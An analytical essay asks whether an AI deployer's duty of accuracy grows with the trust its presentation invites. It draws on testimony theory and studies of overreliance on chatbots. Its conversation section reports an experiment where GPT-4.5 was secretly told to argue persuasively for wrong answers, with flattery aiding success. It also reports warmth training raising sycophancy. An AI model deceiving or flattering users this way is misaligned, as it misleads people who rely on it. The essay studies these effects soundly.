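# Should an AI's duty of accuracy grow with the trust it invites?

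## What the question asks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, and some of the answers are false. How readily people believe the answers depends partly on how often the model is right and partly on how a company presents it, including the name at the top of the page, the tone, the citations and any claim to expertise. On one view, called the scaling claim, a company that invites more trust in these ways owes its users more accuracy. Others think that companies owe the same accuracy however they present a model, or that the duty depends on how many people act on the answers and how much an error can hurt them.

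Suppose two companies and a clinic use the same AI model, which gets 6% of health questions wrong in all three places. The first company puts it on a bare web page, in a text box labeled "experimental". The second sells it under a familiar brand as a general assistant that offers to help with anything. The clinic puts it in its patient portal as a health adviser, under the clinic's own name. Does the clinic owe its patients more accuracy than the first company owes its visitors?

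The clinic's adviser has real counterparts. Palmer (2026) reported for STAT News in April that a small number of American hospitals were launching their own chatbots to win back health questions that patients now take to commercial ones. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day. One of the hospital groups, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, told the trade publication HealthLeaders that it "should be a trusted source of health information" for its patients, and the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) describes the product as "a safe option". In New Jersey, Atlantic Health (2026) announced a similar chatbot that "delivers trusted, personalized health guidance". *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this chatbot launched in an introductory "beta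 phase", so patients were invited to trust it and cautioned about it at the same time.

These products draw on the patient's own medical records, and Atlantic Health's also follows decision pathways that clinicians defined, so they may well be more accurate than a bare model. The invented example deliberately leaves out such differences and holds the error rate fixed, so any extra duty the clinic has must come from how it presents the model, or from who uses it and for what.

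### Trust, reliance and invitation

Reliance means acting on an output or forming a belief based on it, whatever one feels about the source. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses several candidates, including the other person's goodwill, their interest in keeping the relationship going, and a commitment they have made. Philosophers agree more about how to tell trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier gave the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only predicted what he would do. Someone who trusts also thinks that the other person *ought* to come through. Here, trust means relying on a source and thinking that it ought to be right and has let one down if it is not.

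Researchers who run experiments on AI advice distinguish trust from reliance differently. They treat trust as an attitude, which they usually measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which they observe case by case as people accept or reject advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A patient who cannot get an appointment for three weeks may be in that position.

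Talk of trusting an AI system can stand for an expectation that users have of the people who built it or put their name to it. A patient whom the clinic's adviser misleads, for example, can feel let down by the clinic. The question therefore depends less than it first seems to on whether anyone can trust software itself in the fuller sense. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) raises the fair doubt that AI systems have no goodwill towards us and no motive to act in our interests, which makes it odd to trust them the way people trust a doctor. On Katherine Hawley's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. A role can confer such a commitment, welcome or not, and running a clinic is a role of that sort, though putting an unfinished text box on the web is much less of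 one.

Invited trust is the trust that a system's presentation would lead a reasonable user to place in it. Actual trust is the trust a particular user has, which can be much higher or lower. For example, a visitor who takes every word from the experimental text box as settled fact trusts it more than the company invited, while a patient who thinks all chatbots are rubbish trusts the clinic's adviser less than the clinic invited. The law may come to use a similar test. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, predict that judges will consider what users could reasonably expect, and that a free service will create lower expectations than a specialised paid one or one from a trusted body such as a bank or a public administration.

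Philosophers call trust justified when a person has good evidence for it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that trust can be either one without the other. A clinic's name is ordinarily good evidence of careful medical advice, so a patient's trust may be justified. But six in a hundred answers are wrong, so that trust may not be well-grounded. The clinic invited the trust by supplying the evidence for it, which accounts for much of the appeal of the claim that the duty of accuracy should grow with the trust an AI invites.

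### Accuracy, and who is answerable for it

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are true. Calibration is how well the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions, giving eighty answers as certain and twenty as "about 70% likely", and makes six errors, all among the twenty. It is well calibrated, because it was right on all eighty of the certain answers and on fourteen of the other twenty. If it had given all hundred answers as certain, its accuracy would still be 94%, but it would be overconfident, and a reader couldn't tell which answers to check.

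A duty of accuracy is an obligation to take the steps needed for outputs to be true often enough, not a guarantee that each one is true. It differs from a duty of honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) give the example of a Greek general who tells her king that they will win the battle, relying on her usual oracle's prediction. *Honesty and Its Limits* counts her as honest, even if the oracle is unreliable, provided she believes that the king would also want to plan by an oracle. But the king may also need someone to have checked the oracle's record.

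Two parties might have to do that checking: the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users in a product. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" for both, but Sadeddine and colleagues separate them, since a company can offer the public a model that another company made. The roles can be hard to tell apart in practice. Palmer credits the clinical AI company K Health with engineering Hartford's chatbot, while HealthLeaders credits K Health and the hospital group jointly. The deployer usually chooses the name, the wording and the place where users meet the system, while the developer has more control over how often the model is wrong. The party that does more to invite trust may therefore be less able to improve the answers.

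### Three answers, and where they part

Someone who thinks the duty is the same for every AI will hold the text box, the assistant and the clinic's adviser to the same standard of accuracy, because a false statement about a drug is just as false under any label. Someone who thinks the duty grows with the trust invited will expect the most accuracy from the clinic and the least from the company with the text box.

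The remaining answer ties the duty to what actually happens to users. In one version, the duty grows with reliance, so a text box with ten million users who act on its answers has a stricter duty than a clinic's adviser that nobody opens. In the other, it grows with the stakes, meaning how much a user could lose from an error. An invitation to trust matters in the reliance version only if people take it up, and in the stakes version it doesn't matter at all. The stakes version therefore rejects the scaling claim, as the flat duty does, but it also denies that a single standard fits every subject.

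The clinic's adviser is a poor test of these views because it combines a strong invitation to trust with high stakes. Two other cases separate these factors. In the first, a national museum offers the same model under its own name as an expert guide to its paintings. A visitor asks when an artist finished a canvas and gets an answer that is ten years off, but no harm results. In the second, someone asks the experimental text box whether it is safe to take a common painkiller with a blood thinner. Nobody invited that person to trust the answer, but a wrong one could put them in hospital.

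| Presentation and question | Flat duty | Duty scales with invited trust | Duty scales with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, date of a painting | Same as the rest | Low | Low |
| Museum guide, date of a painting | Same as the rest | High | Low |
| Text box, two drugs together | Same as the rest | Low | High |
| Clinic's adviser, two drugs together | Same as the rest | High | High |

The two middle rows are the disputed ones. Anyone who thinks the museum let its visitor down, even though no harm resulted, has some sympathy with the scaling claim. In the blood thinner case, a reader who finds the word "experimental" a feeble excuse is giving weight to something other than the trust a system invites.

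Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a speaker, Norma, who has read the weather report and believes, with good reason, that it will stay dry. Bob asks her about rain because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the wet. They argue that Norma should not flatly tell him it won't rain, although she could if he were only deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her evidence and the way she presents herself are the same in both conversations, and only Bob's possible loss differs. Under their conversational rule, which they call Consideration, a speaker should not say something if they have reason to think that the listener, given the listener's stakes and the speaker's evidence, would not rely on it.

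The same paper also partly supports the other side. Its authors argue that what a speaker may honestly say depends on her social role. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, but refusing to answer a question outside that role might be dishonest. They think the role of today's AI systems, and therefore the standard, is unclear because people use one chatbot as friend, doctor, legal adviser and research assistant by turns. A clinic that puts its name on a health adviser removes much of that uncertainty. A general assistant is the harder case because it might be in any of these roles at any moment. Either point should be applied to accuracy with some caution, since the paper is about honesty, and its authors hold that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

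### Two ways to meet a higher duty

If the scaling claim is right, a clinic that falls short of its duty can make the adviser more accurate, say by cutting the errors from six in a hundred to one. Or it can leave the model alone and invite less trust, by taking its name off the page, dropping the word "trusted", or having the adviser say when it is unsure. The rival views limit the second remedy. On a flat duty, inviting less trust doesn't change what the clinic owes. On the reliance version, it helps only if patients actually rely less on the answers, and on the stakes version it doesn't help, because the blood thinner is as dangerous as before. Hedging fits all the views better in Norma's case. In the paper, she may tell Bob what she thinks if she hedges it properly, because Bob can then judge for himself whether to risk the hike.

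Each remedy has limits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which explicit labels slightly lowered the trust that people reported but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed them. Improving accuracy may itself invite more trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that people check a model less as it becomes more accurate, so the errors that remain are more likely to go unnoticed.

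### How far people already trust AI answers

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and region. Each person saw two of six topics, picked at random, and rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six kinds of source, including AI chatbots, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

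On health, 66.9% of respondents said they trusted chatbots at least somewhat, and 18.0% very much. The figures were 69.0% and 18.7% for legal matters, and 63.0% and 15.6% for elections. Only about 670 people rated each topic, so the two-point gap between health and law is too small to be meaningful. On all three topics, people trusted chatbots more than they trusted newspapers and television or social media, and less than they trusted experts, online search, or friends and family. People generally trusted chatbots, except for advice on personal relationships, where 37.6% trusted them at least somewhat.

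These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. People join Prolific by choice and tend to be comfortable online. In this sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, against 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. After adjusting for age, gender, education and politics, people who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.6 times the odds of trusting them on health, and 4.5 times on law. The survey doesn't show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use, but either way a sample with so many users will look more trusting than the public is.

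The questions were about AI chatbots in general, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot among the examples, so the answers measure actual trust in something close to the general assistant. The survey did not test how much a clinic's name would add to that trust, or how much the word "experimental" would reduce it. But if around two-thirds of respondents already have some trust in a chatbot's health information before any clinic has asked for it, they will presumably bring some of that trust to the text box too.

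## How AI systems gain trust, and whether users catch their errors

Surveys show that people trust chatbots, but they can't show how much of that trust comes from the way companies present them. To measure this, researchers have to keep the answers the same, change one feature of the presentation, and randomly assign people to a version. Random assignment makes the trust people already had about equal in both groups, so any difference in reliance must come from the feature. Few experiments on AI advice meet all these conditions. Many change the answers along with the presentation, or compare people who found something convincing with people who did not.

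The harm wrong answers do also depends on whether users catch them. If users caught nearly every error, a company could invite a great deal of trust and do little harm. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, especially when the user would have been right without it. A system's acceptance rate of wrong answers is the share that users act on without catching the error.

### Fluency and confidence

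In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions that registered doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). The researchers then showed lay people doctors' answers mixed with AI answers from both groups.

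In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. They called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, against 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. Average trustworthiness on a five-point scale was 3.85 for the doctors' answers, 4.26 for the high-accuracy AI answers and 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones. The gap between the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy AI answers could easily be due to chance, so people trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors'. However, an answer could be labelled low-accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of the answers that people trusted were debatable rather than false.

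Fluency is the obvious explanation, but the researchers did not test it on its own. To do so, they would have had to rewrite the doctors' answers in smoother prose and see whether trust went up. Participants found both groups of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and the doctors' replies reprinted in the paper are clipped and full of typing errors. But software measures of length and readability showed no reliable difference between the groups, which counts a little against the explanation.

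The argument that people trust AI text because it sounds confident rests partly on an analogy with witnesses. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people go by how sure a witness sounds, even when the testimony contradicts itself. They suggest that AI text may be compelling for the same reason. If a chatbot states guesses and facts in the same tone, readers can't use its tone to tell them apart.

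### Citations

Citations ought to make errors easier to catch, because readers can check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system they built to answer questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and to show the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

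With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians followed CORA's advice far more often when a passage seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the correct answer in 76.9% of decisions (93 of 121) if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34% (17 of 50) if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 92% of decisions (23 of 25) if no passage seemed to support CORA's answer. If a passage did seem to support it, they kept their own answer in only 34.8% (8 of 23) and switched to the wrong one in the other 15.

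Those last two groups are very small. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from about 17% to 53%, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. A bigger problem with attributing the drop to citations is that support was not assigned at random. The physicians judged the passages after they had seen CORA's answer, and a physician who was already half convinced may have read a passage more generously. Some questions may also be confusing enough to mislead both physicians and the model. Because every physician saw citations, the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted more or fewer wrong answers without them.

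Going along with an answer was a sensible habit when the cited passages seemed to support it. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the physicians who rated the passages saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time on the others. The habit failed in the minority of cases where a passage was on the right topic but didn't establish the answer.

Ordinary users would probably check less carefully than these physicians, who had to rate every passage before continuing and saw the relevant sentences highlighted. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, click through to check the source. Chanda and colleagues also hid the names of the sources so that doctors would judge the text and not the reputation of a guideline, whereas ordinary products display those names.

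Chanda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives better evidence about cause. People said they trusted AI answers more when the answers had citations, even if the researchers had picked those citations at random, with no connection to accuracy. But the experiment measured what people said, and their decisions might have changed less.

### Displayed reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Developers use it because it makes the answers more accurate. Products often show users these steps, a summary of them, or just a status word such as "analysing". But the steps do not always match the process that led to the answer.

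Lack and colleagues argue that displaying a model's reasoning encourages people to defer to it. Text such as "on reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resembles a person thinking, so users come to see the system as capable of making judgments for them. That alone would not make them defer to it, since they know a random stranger can think but would not ask one to work out a drug dose. They also have to believe that the system reasons better than they do. Lack and colleagues trace that belief to decades of publicity about machines that outperform experts, including medical papers comparing AI with clinicians, few of which had a design that could support such a claim. They conclude that companies and teachers should discourage people from asking models to explain their outputs.

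The paper is a conceptual argument without an experiment, and it explicitly does not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. The relevant experiments tested other kinds of explanation. Lack and colleagues cite work in which an explanation with random content still raised trust in an AI, and Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps on scans made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. These results make the worry reasonable, but they don't fully support the recommendation, because a reader who can see the reasoning steps may also spot a bad one.

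### Warmth

The evidence that a warm manner makes people trust a chatbot is thin. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises earlier research in which perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more than perceived competence did, but affected reliance only indirectly, by nudging people to accept answers when they were very unsure. When *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people to explain how they had treated a chatbot's answers, only seven mentioned warmth. Four of them saw it as a negative, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

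Training a chatbot to be warm can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote answers from real chatbot conversations in a friendlier style, trained five models on them, and compared each model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions made more errors on all four, by 7.43 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. To check whether the training itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. In the preprint of the same work, *Training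 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), they also told two models to be warm without training them, and found a weaker, less consistent loss of accuracy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation that training models to be warm makes them less accurate. They trained models on a similar collection of conversations, once with the answers rewritten to be warm and once with the original answers. A small model from Meta's open Llama family fell from 74% to 65% on the test of common misconceptions in both versions. They conclude that the training material caused most of the decline, because casual conversations differ so much from the test questions.

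Differences between the two controls may explain some of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the answers to be terse and neutral, while Shi and colleagues kept the original wording and used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to lose existing knowledge. Shi and colleagues also found some harm from warmth. When they trained on material closer to the tests, a Llama model trained to be warm about everything fell from 50% to 27% on a test of honesty under pressure, while a version trained to be warm only when giving emotional support fell to 42%. Indiscriminate warmth therefore looks risky, although it may reduce accuracy less than Ibrahim and colleagues first estimated.

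Neither team measured whether users relied more on the warm models. If they do, a company that makes its chatbot friendlier could lead users to trust it more while making it less accurate.

### Claimed expertise

The third experiment by Shekar and colleagues is the closest test of what a clinic gains by putting its name on an adviser. They randomly assigned 100 people to be told that the answers they were about to read came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. Every group read the same mixture of doctors' and AI responses, so a difference between the groups would show the effect of the label.

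The labels made little difference overall. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label had no measurable effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. People also trusted answers attributed to a doctor with AI assistance less than those attributed to a doctor alone. With about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the results don't support the idea that a medical title makes people accept bad advice. A clinic's chatbot is closer to a doctor with AI assistance than to a doctor alone, so the clinic may gain less trust from its name than a human doctor would.

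Museums may lend authority in a similar way. In *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), researchers showed visitors to an art museum the output of an emotion-detection system of doubtful reliability. Many visitors believed the system's account of their feelings over their own memory. Separating the museum's influence from the system's would require testing the same system in a less respected setting.

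### Conversation

Most experiments on AI advice show people a single answer, but in practice users can argue with the chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on these exchanges. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a plain messaging window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

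In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to say false things. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

The third experiment, with 420 students, compared these conversations with a hint, a single message that named an answer and gave no reason. On the last of the five questions, the adviser always backed a wrong answer after students had chosen the right one and were, on average, 95% confident in it. Students switched to the wrong answer in 42% of cases after a conversation and in 17% after a hint. Jones and colleagues assigned the two formats at random, so conversation caused the difference. But the conversations combined reasons, replies to objections and some friendliness, and the experiment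 doesn't separate their effects.

Giving reasons also helped people catch errors. On the four earlier questions, among students who got no feedback on their answers, the conversational adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Bare hints were about equally persuasive whether they were true or false. This is some evidence against the advice to keep models from giving reasons, since people evidently used the arguments to tell good answers from bad, though poorly.

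Participants could tell true answers from false ones only where they already knew something. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over a false one when the participant started out 90% confident, and about one point when the participant started out 50% confident. People who ask a chatbot about a painkiller and a blood thinner usually don't know the answer, so they are like the participants who started out 50% confident.

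Of the tactics the researchers tracked, flattery had the most consistent link with success. An adviser that flattered the participant in its opening message had about two and a half times the odds of winning them over. Appeals to authority were linked with failure, though that link faded once the researchers accounted for the other tactics. The tactics were not assigned at random, so these links may not be causal. For example, an adviser may appeal to authority because the argument is already going badly.

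### Whether users learn which adviser to believe

Jones and colleagues designed the experiments mainly to test whether people learn from an adviser's record. On the first four questions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

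| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
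| 4, human | Participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the third experiment, the adviser's record made no clear difference when students got no feedback. An adviser that had been wrong four times out of four talked 48% of students out of a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 38% for an adviser with a perfect record, and the gap could be chance. With feedback, students told the advisers apart, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded only 21%. The researchers assigned feedback at random, so the experiment is good evidence that feedback helped students tell the advisers apart.

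Feedback did not stop every student from following a bad adviser, however. In the first experiment, where the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, students still switched to the adviser's answer 61% of the time after feedback had exposed four errors. Unsure people often change their answers anyway, and the researchers put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%, so the adviser's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests.

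After the second experiment, students rated the adviser that was never right as mistaken more often than the one that was always right, but they had followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues had expected people to do better, because people in older studies of human advice could judge an adviser without being told the answers. That advice came as numbers, such as the year of a historical event, often with a range. A wide range showed that the adviser was unsure, and a wild guess showed that the adviser was unreliable. An AI adviser that defends one of two options in confident prose provides neither clue.

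The fourth experiment compared AI with people. Jones and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and paired some of them with another participant, who was told to argue for an assigned answer. The rest talked to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Over all the conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. Even on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, participants who disagreed with the AI ended up agreeing with it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the human.

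People seem to have responded more to what the AI wrote than to the belief that they were talking to an AI. Nobody told them whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly all of those who talked to GPT-5 realized it was an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they had an AI, and that belief made no reliable difference to whether they gave in. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend answers they might not understand, so the result doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or a physics teacher.

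These percentages don't measure how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes by accident, among many correct answers, and hasn't been instructed to defend them. The finding about feedback applies more readily to everyday use, because chatbot users often get no feedback. A museum visitor who hears the wrong date for a painting will probably never find out. A patient who follows bad advice and feels worse may blame the illness.

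### Checking outside the laboratory

People with real problems might check more carefully than students with nothing at stake. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, looked for signs of this in 153 Reddit posts, written between January 2023 and January 2026 by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the posts, the writer reported checking the advice independently, by asking another model, looking up an authoritative source or consulting a professional. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course, but most posts mentioned neither kind of check.

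The researchers argue that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and was reassuring. The legal style did have effects of its own. One user said that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law. But Owens and colleagues had no comparison group that received the same advice in plainer language, so their explanation is an interpretation of what people wrote. Their figures also depend on what people chose to mention. Someone may have phoned a solicitor and not said so, so the share with no reported check is an upper limit on the share who didn't check. People who relied on AI and told nobody are missing from the data.

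Asking other users is an unreliable way to catch an AI's errors. Posts in the legal forums drew only 2.5 reactions on average, though about 66% of the human replies discussed the substance of the case. Posts in the technology forums averaged 38.4 reactions, but only 11% of the human replies were substantive. About 13% of the posts described invented or incorrect law or citations. In one, a lawyer said that GPT-4 had fabricated nine of the ten cases cited in a motion.

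In medicine, two recent trials randomly assigned AI tools to people with health questions of their own. In one, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot and then followed their care. Only 17% of those with access used it. For those who did, the chatbot is estimated to have cut the chance of receiving any prescription by 27 percentage points, raised diagnostic testing by 16 points and lowered return visits within two weeks by 7 points. Patients with access also reported less smooth communication with their doctors and less intention to follow medical advice. The chatbot's advice therefore changed patients' care and competed with their trust in their physicians. These outcomes don't show how often the chatbot was wrong or whether anyone noticed.

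The other trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered adults in the United States either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of a structured assistant that helped them prepare to see a doctor. Those who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared, to feel confident about what to ask and to want to use the tool again. Independent clinicians rated all three as similarly safe, but they judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, so users had good reason to prefer them.

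### Distrust, and the trust that users bring

Psychologists have documented both "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer's advice less than its record deserves, and "algorithm appreciation", in which they trust it too much. When participants in *The Decision to Verify* were asked to explain themselves, 31 said they distrusted chatbots by default, 19 said they trusted them, and most didn't mention trust.

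Doctors can be harder on AI than lay people are. Shekar and colleagues had one group of physicians rate answers with the source shown and another group rate them blind. Those who knew the source rated the AI's answers well below the doctors', while the blind group saw no reliable difference. By a simple count of cases, the physicians in the CORA experiment also erred towards caution. They passed up a correct answer from CORA 61 times and replaced their own correct answer with CORA's wrong one 17 times. Distrust can also do harm, since someone who ignores a correct warning about two drugs may end up in hospital, as may someone who believes a false reassurance.

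Aversion to AI and appreciation of it can coexist because people respond to different things. In the label experiment, people trusted an answer slightly more when told it came from a doctor than when told it came from an AI. *If These Walls Could Talk* cites a finance experiment with the opposite result, in which people relied too heavily on advice merely because they knew an AI had produced it. People's general beliefs about AI seem to depend a good deal on the task and on who is asking.

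Only some of these experiments can separate such beliefs from the trust a presentation creates. The random labels and the random citations can, because people with the same mix of prior attitudes saw different presentations. The comparison of conversation with a bare hint can too, though it bundles several features. In the CORA experiment and the Reddit posts, nobody saw the same advice without the citations or the lawyerly tone, so neither can separate the two.

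The clean comparisons suggest that a claim of expertise adds less trust than one might expect, and that a long, well-argued conversation adds more. The adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had no brand, claimed no qualifications and came with a warning, yet people often gave in to it from the first question. The company with the text box labeled "experimental" offers visitors much the same thing. If a reasonable user would take patient, fluent explanation as a sign that the source knows the subject, the company has invited more trust than its label implies, and the text box is more like the clinic's adviser than it first appeared.

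## How an invitation to trust creates an obligation, and who bears it

The company behind the text box may owe its visitors more care if the box invites more trust than its label indicates. That depends on whether inviting trust creates an obligation. Philosophers have debated the human version of this question in the study of testimony, their word for any case of one person telling another something, in court or out of it.

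### What a speaker takes on

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling you a fact from merely saying it where you can hear. Suppose you look as if you need the time, and a passer-by tells you it's noon. If you have no doubts about her watch but don't treat her word as any reason to believe her, she can fairly feel slighted. She has no such grievance against a bystander who overhears her and ignores it. Hinchman's explanation is that she invited only you to trust her.

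On Hinchman's definition, a speaker sincerely tells a listener something if he recognises three intentions behind her assertion. She intends him to gain access to an entitlement to believe it, she intends him to recognise that intention, and she intends the entitlement to come directly from his recognising the first intention. Contrary evidence can defeat the entitlement. Understanding her gives the listener access to it, but he acquires it only if he trusts her.

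In exchange, the speaker takes on an obligation to the listener. If someone challenges his belief, he can ask her for her reasons. If she has none, he can complain that she misled him, which the bystander cannot do. Her reasons may not need to be elaborate. If she told him it was raining, "I just looked" will usually be enough. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, describes the speaker as taking responsibility for the truth of her statement, and argues that this makes the statement a reason to believe. Taking responsibility in this way is an assurance, and the theory built on it is the assurance view.

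Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, finds a key argument for the view in the way people refer challenges to whoever told them something. If a patient's sister doubts that two drugs are safe together, the patient can say that the clinic told her they were, and it is then the clinic's job to answer the sister's next question. But a student who writes a very confident exam answer takes on no such responsibility, because nobody expects readers to rely on it to settle the question. Confident prose therefore gives an assurance only if the setting also suggests that someone is offering the answer for use, as a patient portal plainly does.

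A speaker can also assert something without inviting anyone to believe it on her authority. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone says that the ancients discussed the liar paradox long before St Paul, adds "don't take my word for it", and names a book to look in. A chatbot's citations also point readers to a source, but they may strengthen the invitation to trust, since people said they trusted AI answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones.

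Hinchman also considers invitations that reach people the speaker never had in mind. A host puts up party invitations around the block, meant for the neighbours, and strangers from other streets turn up. The host can say that they weren't invited, but is still responsible for leading them to think they were. A company that meant its text box only for curious programmers is in much the same position if anyone can open the page and get a patient, fluent explanation of their medication.

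### Whether a statement is only evidence

On the evidential view, a statement is evidence about the world. A patient should treat the clinic's answer like a thermometer reading and believe it as far as the clinic's record warrants. As Nickel points out, this leaves the listener responsible for what she concludes from the evidence, so the view has trouble explaining how she could pass that responsibility to anyone else.

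Moran objects that speech would be a strange sort of evidence. The speaker produces it to get the listener to believe something, which makes it look like "doctored evidence". Maitra and Nolan (2008), in *Why Take Our Word For It?*, illustrate the worry with a barometer. If you learn that somebody is entering its readings by hand, you have to wonder about that person's motives.

Maitra and Nolan nevertheless defend an evidential theory. They argue that when a speaker tells you something, she stakes her reputation as an informant on its truth, and seeing her do so gives you evidence for what she says. This theory fits AI products fairly well. A hospital has a lot of reputation to lose and an unbranded text box has almost none, so patients have better evidence for believing the hospital.

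The theory is less helpful about obligation. If the clinic's adviser misleads a patient and word gets around, the clinic loses its stake, as a gambler would. The patient thinks the clinic also owes her something, and a lost bet doesn't explain why it would. But Maitra and Nolan set out to explain how listeners gain knowledge, and someone who accepts their theory can find the obligation elsewhere, most obviously in the duty not to harm people by giving them false beliefs. That duty depends on the harm, so it supports the view that the duty of accuracy should grow with the stakes. The invitation would then matter only if it made people more likely to act on a wrong answer.

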